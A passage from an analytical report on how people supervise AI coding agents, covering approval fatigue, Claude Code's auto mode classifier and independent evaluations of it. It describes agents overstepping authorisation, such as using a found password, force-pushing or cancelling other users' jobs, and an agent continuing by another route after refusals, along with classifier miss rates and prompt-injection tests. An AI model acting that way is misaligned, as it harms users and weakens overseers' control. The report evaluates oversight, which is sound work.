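The largest omission is a test of the precondition claim. A benchmark gives limited and unlimited agents the same tasks, but an operator may refuse to give an unlimited agent any access to a bank account. That agent would then complete no banking tasks, whatever its AgentDojo score. Kolluri and colleagues partly measure this effect by assuming that a person must approve every consequential action by an agent without data tracking. On that assumption, the ordinary GPT-5 agent completes 35.1% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 72.7% for Prudentia. Across all the tasks they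 completed, the ordinary agent needed 52 approvals and Prudentia about 7.

This reverses the result for anyone who would otherwise insist on approving each action, but the first comparison still applies to someone who would have let the agent run unsupervised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging limits by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. That list leaves out how much work people hand over to the agent. To measure this, researchers would have to offer operators both versions of an agent and record which tasks they gave to each.

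## How people supervise agents in recorded use

Records of real use can show some of what benchmarks miss, such as which tasks people give an agent and how closely they then watch it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026.

One of the study's two sources is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic can follow a whole Claude Code session, so it can see how long the agent works, when it stops to ask something and when the user interrupts it. But Claude Code is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software, where they can check much of the work by running it. The other source is the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work. However, Anthropic can't reliably tell which API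 requests belong to the same task, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and assessed each one with the instructions and conversation that came before it. An agent that seems to act alone in this sample may have a human reviewer at a later step that Anthropic can't see.

Privacy constraints kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so Claude estimated how complex each task was, whether a person was involved and whether an action was reversible. Anthropic therefore supplied both the data and the model that classified it, with some checks against internal data. The counts of auto-approvals and interruptions are probably more reliable because they require little judgment.

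### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asks for approval before every file write and shell command by default. Users can also let it run without any manual approval, which the autonomy study calls full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

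Both rates can rise because reviewing an action beforehand and interrupting it are two ways to prevent the same mistake. Suppose the agent is about to rewrite the wrong configuration file. A new user sees a permission prompt and refuses, so never has to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned the prompts off sees the agent start editing the file and stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work, and uses this to argue against rules requiring approval of every action.

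Other explanations fit the same data. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's release in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings steer new users towards manual approval. The curves are also separate averages, so they can't show whether the interruptions happened in the auto-approved sessions.

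Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much, and 14% to users already having enough help or wanting to take the next step themselves.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns as slight, although the rate nearly doubled. The practical effect depends on session length. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. If users were equally likely to interrupt any turn, the share of four-turn sessions with at least one interruption would rise from about 19% to 31%. The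 records can't show whether users watched the uninterrupted sessions or were away from their desks.

### Whether people are watching

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, most often because it had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they asked. But developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review. This association was significant in 48 of 77 comparisons, each pairing a kind of work with a kind of action. Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.

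Volunteers reported these habits themselves, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also don't rule out active monitoring, since someone who approves prompts with little scrutiny may still be watching the output. But they suggest that a record of approvals overstates how much checking took place.

Counting interruptions misses the corrections people make after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back in about 46%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code. Some interruptions came before any code had changed. The tool call that ends the agent's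 planning stage makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. The sample consists of early adopters, and about 16% of sessions come from the logging company's own code repository.

Some developers leave an agent alone for the whole task. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by GitHub's Copilot agent. Developers did not intervene in 58% of them, though they may have read some of these and found nothing to correct. Running several agents at once also makes each one harder to watch. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that more than 10% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent, manage three or more at once at some point each week.

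### Questions from the agent

Claude Code can also return control to the user by stopping to ask a question. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval before acting. The harness can enforce a permission prompt, but these questions depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

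In Baumann and colleagues' logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far less often than in Anthropic's data. Users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, whereas Anthropic found the reverse. The gap may come partly from definitions, because Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. The two samples also contain different users and tasks.

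The timing of an agent's questions matters as well as their frequency. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to pause before it changed code that was critical, in live use or important for security, and 57% wanted it to ask when their instructions were unclear. An agent that asks more often on complex tasks may not pause before changing critical code, because the change itself can be simple, such as a one-line edit to a live payment system.

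### Safeguards in other companies' agents

The API sample gives a rough picture of agents that Anthropic did not build. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering.

| What Claude inferred | Share of tool calls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% | Does not show that the safeguard worked |
| A person involved in some way | 73% | Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none |
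| An irreversible action | 0.8% | Counts calls, not tasks |

The 0.8% figure represents about 8,000 calls in the sample, but it could correspond to a much larger share of tasks. If an agent edits a file 99 times and then emails a customer, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, but the task still includes an irreversible action.

Claude's risk ratings should also be read with caution. Claude gave an average risk of 2.2, on a scale from 1 to 10, to a group of calls that traded cryptocurrency autonomously for profit. Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real. It also believes many of the riskiest-looking calls, such as those that appeared to steal data, came from security tests.

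People seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. Even an average request in *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of traces from Claude and Codex, leads to about 11 tool calls. Anthropic suggests that complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence, but it can't check this because the API data don't show how long someone has used an agent.

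### Fewer interventions and more success inside Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The improvement could have caused the drop in interventions rather than resulted from it, because a more capable agent makes fewer mistakes and gives people less reason to intervene. These figures therefore don't establish whether oversight lowers performance.

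Models, users and the product all changed over those months. In August, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were the most capable models available, and by December the staff had Opus 4.5. Anthropic was improving Claude Code daily, and its employees were gaining practice. They may also have been choosing different tasks, as they had earlier in the year. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that between February and August, average human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the share of transcripts in which staff used Claude to build new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. A comparison of two dates can't separate the effect of less human input from the effects of such changes.

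The two figures may not describe the same sessions either. The success rate covers only the hardest category of task, while the intervention count is an average per session. Interventions could have decreased mainly on easier tasks and stayed constant on the hard ones, where success doubled. Claude judged both difficulty and success. Anthropic gives no absolute rates, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

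How often people intervene is also a measure of oversight rather than controllability. The staff could presumably stop Claude Code as easily in December as in August, but they did so less often. Even if intervening less had caused the improvement, that would not show that removing the ability to stop it would help.

The later study of 400,000 sessions shows how the user's expertise could produce a similar pattern. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve. Novices' sessions reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. Agents therefore did more between prompts in the groups that succeeded more often, but people who understand a task can give better instructions, which would explain both results. The success rates are adjusted for the kind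 of work, its estimated value, the month and whether the user's occupation was in software. However, Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts used to judge success, so how a session went may have affected both ratings.

Users still gave direction when agents took long runs of actions. Anthropic found that in an average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

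### Whether models could handle more autonomy

The autonomy study argues for a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Besides the internal results, its main evidence is how long Claude Code works in a turn. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with new releases if better models were the only cause.

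This suggests that users' trust, their choice of tasks or changes to the product contributed to the longer turns. It doesn't show that the same models could have worked alone for longer without more failures. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users grew quickly. OpenAI's data suggest that people have since delegated larger tasks. According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Delegating larger tasks could narrow the overhang, but models also improved over the same period.

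Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this directly with the length of a turn, because METR measures how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. Whether a model can "handle" more autonomy also depends on the failure rate its user can accept. An agent that fails half the time is ready to work alone only where failures do little harm and are easy to spot.

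Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, and 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. This gives some reason for caution, though differences between the projects may explain part of the gap, since nobody assigned developers to either way of working.

Developers limit agents' autonomy mostly for reasons of control. ITmedia's *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる* covers a 2026 survey of 2,063 developers by the research firm SlashData. Only 7% said that nothing limited the autonomy they gave agents, and 34% cited the difficulty of estimating a task's cost in advance as a limit. SlashData says that the three main limits all concern whether developers can manage what an agent does, not whether it can do the task. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy,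 more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

Those answers support the precondition claim, that people delegate more when they have better controls, but the same developers' reported practice doesn't. Wu and colleagues found no significant association in any of 110 comparisons between autonomy in a kind of work and use of a particular safeguard. A survey at one point in time could miss an effect of safeguards on delegation, for example if cautious developers both add safeguards and delegate less.

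## Replacing approval prompts with an automated check in Claude Code

Many users of Claude Code stopped reading its permission prompts or turned them off. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise and API customers still had to switch it on then, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

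Auto mode replaces approval prompts with an automated check. Whether this helps users depends on how many dangerous actions each control stops and how much harmless work it delays.

### How people answered the prompts

Users approved 93% of permission prompts when auto mode was new, and 97% by August. Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of it too, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. The steps users took to avoid prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

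In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using a faster tool.

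In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. People who did this could approve 97% of prompts and still catch most of the dangerous ones, but a survey can't establish whether respondents actually do it.

Salerno and colleagues also warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may be tired or behind on a deadline, and a tool that learns from those clicks would turn inattentive approvals into a standing rule.

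### How auto mode decides

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent first lists the branches. This runs without a check because it can't change anything. Actions covered by the user's own narrow permission rules also run without a check, but auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let any code run. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the developer can review them and undo them through version control.

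A command to delete branches from a shared server goes to the classifier, a language model with written criteria for what to block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags the action, the second reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The second stage should block this deletion, because the request was vague and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

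Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Leaving out tool results keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier. A separate program scans those results before the agent reads them. But the classifier also can't check facts about the agent's environment. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection.

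When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. It may try again, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

This arrangement keeps work moving, but it can leave people unsure what their refusal achieved. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The researchers recommend that tools let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Auto mode makes that distinction harder to draw, because the person may never learn that the classifier blocked anything.

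### The first evaluation in counts

Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it allows. The table converts the published rates into counts, assuming that nearly all the everyday calls were harmless.

| Actions tested | What the table counts | First stage alone | Both stages |
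|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions let through | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

An action is overeager when the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second stage reduces wrongful blocks on everyday work by 95% but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions, which is an example of the claimed trade-off within a single check.

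How useful the second stage is depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, the second stage would prevent nearly 800 wrongful blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through. A wrongful block usually leads to one retry, so the second stage would be worth having if the extra dangerous action did less harm than 800 retries. An unwanted file on a test machine probably would do less harm than that, but a wiped production database probably would not.

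Wrongful blocks should also rarely require the person to step in. If 0.4% of harmless calls are blocked, an agent would need to make about 5,000 of them to reach 20 wrongful blocks. The limit therefore mainly affects agents that keep attempting something the classifier rejects.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier would receive, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new cases. The set also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

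In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change it tried outweighed the benefits.

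Anthropic also acknowledged that people who had been carefully approving every action would arguably be worse off with auto mode. So in the spring, it was recommending auto mode mainly to people who had turned permission checks off. To make auto mode the default for everyone else, Anthropic needed to know how carefully users typically reviewed actions before approving them.

### The study of 1,053 testers

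Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers knew they were in a study, but not which behaviour it measured. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

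| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, because the testers rarely caught what it missed. They refused 5% of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

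The share of dangerous commands that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's share stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall share, since 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Perhaps they saw little reason to refuse, because they were working in someone else's test environment and had no code or data of their own to lose. A person guarding their company's database might read more closely. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the planted command. If it didn't, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the beginning.

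The study also measures only whether harmful commands were stopped, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused. The 0.4% from the first evaluation makes heavy over-blocking unlikely, but it comes from different actions and an earlier version of the classifier.

People did much better in a smaller independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving tasks such as email, travel and purchases, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance. Rule-writers blocked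 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review.

By Yan's counts, the rule-writers blocked about 40% of the overreach. Adding the two gaps to that figure gives about 60% for per-action approval and about 54% for automated review. The groups were so small that the difference between 60% and 54% may be chance, but there is no sign of the huge lead the classifier had in Anthropic's study. The automated review was not Anthropic's product, and the participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They answered only 18 prompts, had practised on examples, and were judging familiar matters rather than shell commands.

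The two results suggest that people's catch rate depends heavily on what the prompt asks them to judge and how many prompts came before it. They don't support a general claim that people are poor reviewers, but the conditions in Anthropic's study are probably closer to those of a developer who faces dozens of shell commands a day. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

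### Output and harm in real sessions

Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Because these people chose the mode, it may not account for the whole difference. Developers who run several agents at once have the most to gain from fewer prompts, and they would probably produce more pull requests anyway. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality.

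*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. A permission prompt is itself an interruption, so removing prompts would lengthen these stretches even if the agent got no more done. If both figures are accurate, and uninterrupted stretches grew ninefold while output grew by only a quarter, waiting for approval can't have been the main thing holding developers back.

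The August switch allows a better comparison than either figure. Pro, Max and Team users got the new default on 14 August, and Enterprise users were to get it later. Anthropic could compare how output changed among Team and Enterprise users over the same weeks, regardless of which individuals wanted the new mode.

Anthropic's evidence on harm has a similar weakness. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

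These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each type, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 in auto mode. The reported rates would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, even though auto mode has the lower rate. Anthropic doesn't report how often each type of session was flagged, so the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall.

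People may also use manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions have more chances to damage production systems, so they would likely have a higher harm rate even if manual approval works well.

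Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". It might be, but false positives alone could produce that number. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Interpreting the figure would require checking what the classifier blocked.

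Anthropic also paid for outside tests with deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so nearly all of this result comes from the models' own resistance. A pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is more informative about the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

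Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The access limits described earlier follow this approach.

### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode as it stood in April 2026 and got far worse results. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, consists of 128 ordinary requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system holds several jobs with similar names, some of which belong to other tickets or people. A fixed rule determines which ones the user has authorised the agent to act on.

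With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the sessions contained 253 actions that changed something.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the user's authorisation | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Within the user's authorisation | 22 | 89 | 111 |

The false-negative rate was 81.0%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's first evaluation, and the false-positive rate was 19.8%, compared with 0.4%. A language model judged each action against the fixed rule. A person rechecked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44, so judging errors can't explain gaps this large.

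Some of the gap comes from edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. These made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the requests. In Anthropic's tester study, the planted commands were clearly dangerous in any setting. Cancelling a job, by contrast, is routine and becomes harmful only if the job is someone else's. The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so it often can't determine whose job it is. It seems to rely on how drastic an action looks. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a broad group, although differences between the tasks explain part of this gap. For work on live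 production systems, wrongful blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

Ji and colleagues say their numbers don't contradict Anthropic's and shouldn't be applied to everyday use. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a later benchmark of how agents handle such decisions, notes that holding back may be defensible where authorisation is truly unclear, so some of the 22 wrongful blocks may not have been mistakes. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, so the April figures may not describe the current version. For example, the classifier now receives the state of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work.

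Estimated losses depend heavily on the choice of catch rate. The next table applies the measured catch rates to the invented case from the net-value formula, where 1% of tasks involve a harmful action and each one that gets through costs $5,000.

| Who or what checks, and on which actions | Share caught | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, planted commands | 13.6% | $43.20 |
| Auto mode, the same planted commands | 89.0% | $5.50 |
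| Auto mode, 52 real overeager actions | 83% | $8.50 |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench | 19.0% | $40.50 |

An operator who assumed the 89% rate for work that resembles AmPermBench would underestimate the losses about sevenfold. Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so the table doesn't show that people would do better on such work, although the owner of the jobs would at least know which ones were theirs.

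### What the check does to completed tasks

Ji and colleagues also ran the same model on the same AmPermBench requests with all permission checks off, which allows a comparison that Anthropic's tests don't. The model completed 38 of the 128 tasks without touching anything unauthorised when checks were off, and 42 in auto mode. The gain came from restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19 out of 32. The agent did slightly worse at deleting stored files in auto mode.

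Four tasks from a single run could easily be luck. Still, the agent completed no fewer tasks properly even though the classifier wrongly blocked a fifth of authorised actions, presumably because the agent could often find another way. If performance means safe completion, this is mild evidence against the trade-off claim. If the researchers had counted every completed task, including those where the agent also cancelled other people's jobs, the unchecked agent might have scored higher.

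*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result on a different benchmark. It used 682 tasks from SABER, in which a legitimate request can easily lead to harm such as a leaked password or deleted data. An agent with no approval step caused harm in 19.7% of tasks and safely completed 57.4%. An agent with auto mode caused harm less often (14.8%) but also safely completed fewer tasks (44.0%). Auto mode may not account for the whole difference, because the agent without approvals ran in the researchers' own harness and the other ran in Claude Code. The test also used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and a small OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result is more about auto mode's design than the product Anthropic's customers use.

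The same researchers argue that text-based checks fail because they lack information, not because they are too lenient. A clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, and its text doesn't show which. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated workspace, gives a model a short report of what changed, and keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

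Researchers tested Caper inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, using the same models. On SABER, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, and safe completion rose from 44.0% to 45.5%. On a second benchmark, which the researchers built to test this weakness, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and wrongful blocks also fell. In this comparison, a stronger control lowered harm without reducing task completion.

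Caper can do this because most shell commands are reversible if someone saves a copy first. It can't recall an email or a payment, so the isolated workspace has no network access. In the researchers' own harness, Caper took about three seconds to decide on each command, nearly the same as the same model took without the report. The evidence comes from Caper's designers, and neither benchmark included an attacker who knew how it worked.

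### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some of its customers have also set their own limits, such as Kunsman's rule about infrastructure. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out, and that a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts come from marketing interviews with satisfied customers, so the limits they describe are more credible than their praise.

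All three exceptions concern actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else. If people saw prompts only for those, they might read them more carefully. Anthropic's data are weak evidence for this, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes and only 3% of permission prompts. But users often reject a plan just to steer the work, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

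Yan's experiment is less encouraging. The rule-writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved more of the overreaching actions than people in the other groups. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval.

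## Whether human help during a task improves the result

Besides answering permission prompts, people can help an agent with its task by editing its plan, answering its questions or doing a step for it. Two studies from 2025 measured how much such help raises completion rates. Both ran agents on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the rates are out of date, but how the help raised them is still informative.

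### Taking over a step

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a browser extension that lets an agent and a person take turns on the same web page. The agent highlights what it is about to click or type and explains why. If the person does nothing for five seconds, the agent takes the step. The person can also pause the agent, do some steps themselves and then give control back.

The test used 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, and three of the paper's own authors acted as the users.

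| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Human steps per task | All steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.48 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.14 | 7.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.15 | 8.92 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 9.93 |

With GPT-4o, a person who did about a ninth of the usual manual work nearly doubled the completion rate. If performance means what the person and agent finish together, this counts against the trade-off claim, because being able to interrupt the agent led to more completed tasks. The agent itself may not have improved much. It took the final step in 52% of tasks, compared with the 48% it completed alone, so most of the gain seems to come from the person's own work.

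The six-point lead over people working alone amounts to fewer than two of the 27 tasks, and users could overrule the agent's judgment of whether it had succeeded. People paired with Llama, a much weaker model, did worse than people working alone. The difference was only about two tasks, but it is no evidence that being able to take over makes a poor agent worth using.

Counting steps also leaves out the time a person spends watching the agent. A person would watch GPT-4o for about half a minute per task, at up to five seconds per step, even when nothing went wrong. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control, and here the person has five seconds to notice a mistake.

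### Planning together and answering questions

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, proposes a plan in plain English, which the user edits or accepts before the agent acts. The agent can also ask for help during the task, but it is instructed to try its other options first.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human help during a task improves the result, using 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and running code. A language model played the user. It commented on plans, answered questions and supplied a final answer when the agent had none.

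The agent answered 30.3% of questions correctly on its own and 42.6% when o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, simulated the user. It answered 51.9% correctly when GPT-4o simulated the user with a human-written solution plan for each question. The agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks with o4-mini and 10% with GPT-4o and the plans.

Those percentages understate the user's help because they leave out its comments on plans and the final answers it supplied. The better-informed user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29, and the total gain was about 35 tasks. This user's solution plans often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the user not to reveal it, and report leaks in about 6% of tasks where the agent gave the final answer. That check doesn't cover the tasks the user answered itself, so much of the gain may have come from a user who already had the solution.

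The o4-mini user had no solution plans, so its 12-point gain is easier to interpret. But when o4-mini ran the agent without help, it answered 42.5% of the questions in GAIA's separate test set. Although the different questions make this comparison rough, it suggests that running the agent on a better model can improve results about as much as having that model help a weaker one.

Mozannar and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real users can step in whenever they like. But real users also get distracted. In a separate qualitative study, they had 12 people run three tasks at once, including checking whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. One participant corrected the agent's assumption that the user lived outside Washington state. Another noticed that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website but trusted the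 answer anyway. Eight of the 12 complained about delays.

### What stronger models still need to ask

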